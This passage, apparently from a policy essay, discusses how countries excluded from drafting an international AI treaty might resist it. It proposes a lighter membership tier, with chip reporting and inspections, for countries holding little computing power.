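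Excluded countries may also resist rules they had no part in writing. During talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact, the developing countries of the G77 joined China in demanding "full and equal participation of all States". *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as part of a dispute about the role of governments relative to companies and other groups. The demand is evidence that these countries want a place in the negotiations, but not that they would accept inspections. Still, a government with no say in the treaty would find it easier to justify sheltering a firm that the treaty had outlawed.

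The founding members could begin without the last group and offer those countries a lighter form of membership from the first day. A country with fewer than, say, 100 H100-equivalents would make it a crime to help with forbidden training or research, report any AI chips it imported, and admit inspectors when asked. It would take on the heavier duties only if it wanted more chips. This would require little of these countries and remove many places where a member could hide a laboratory. The government in the example would probably still refuse because it wants the firm's business, but members would have far fewer countries left to watch.
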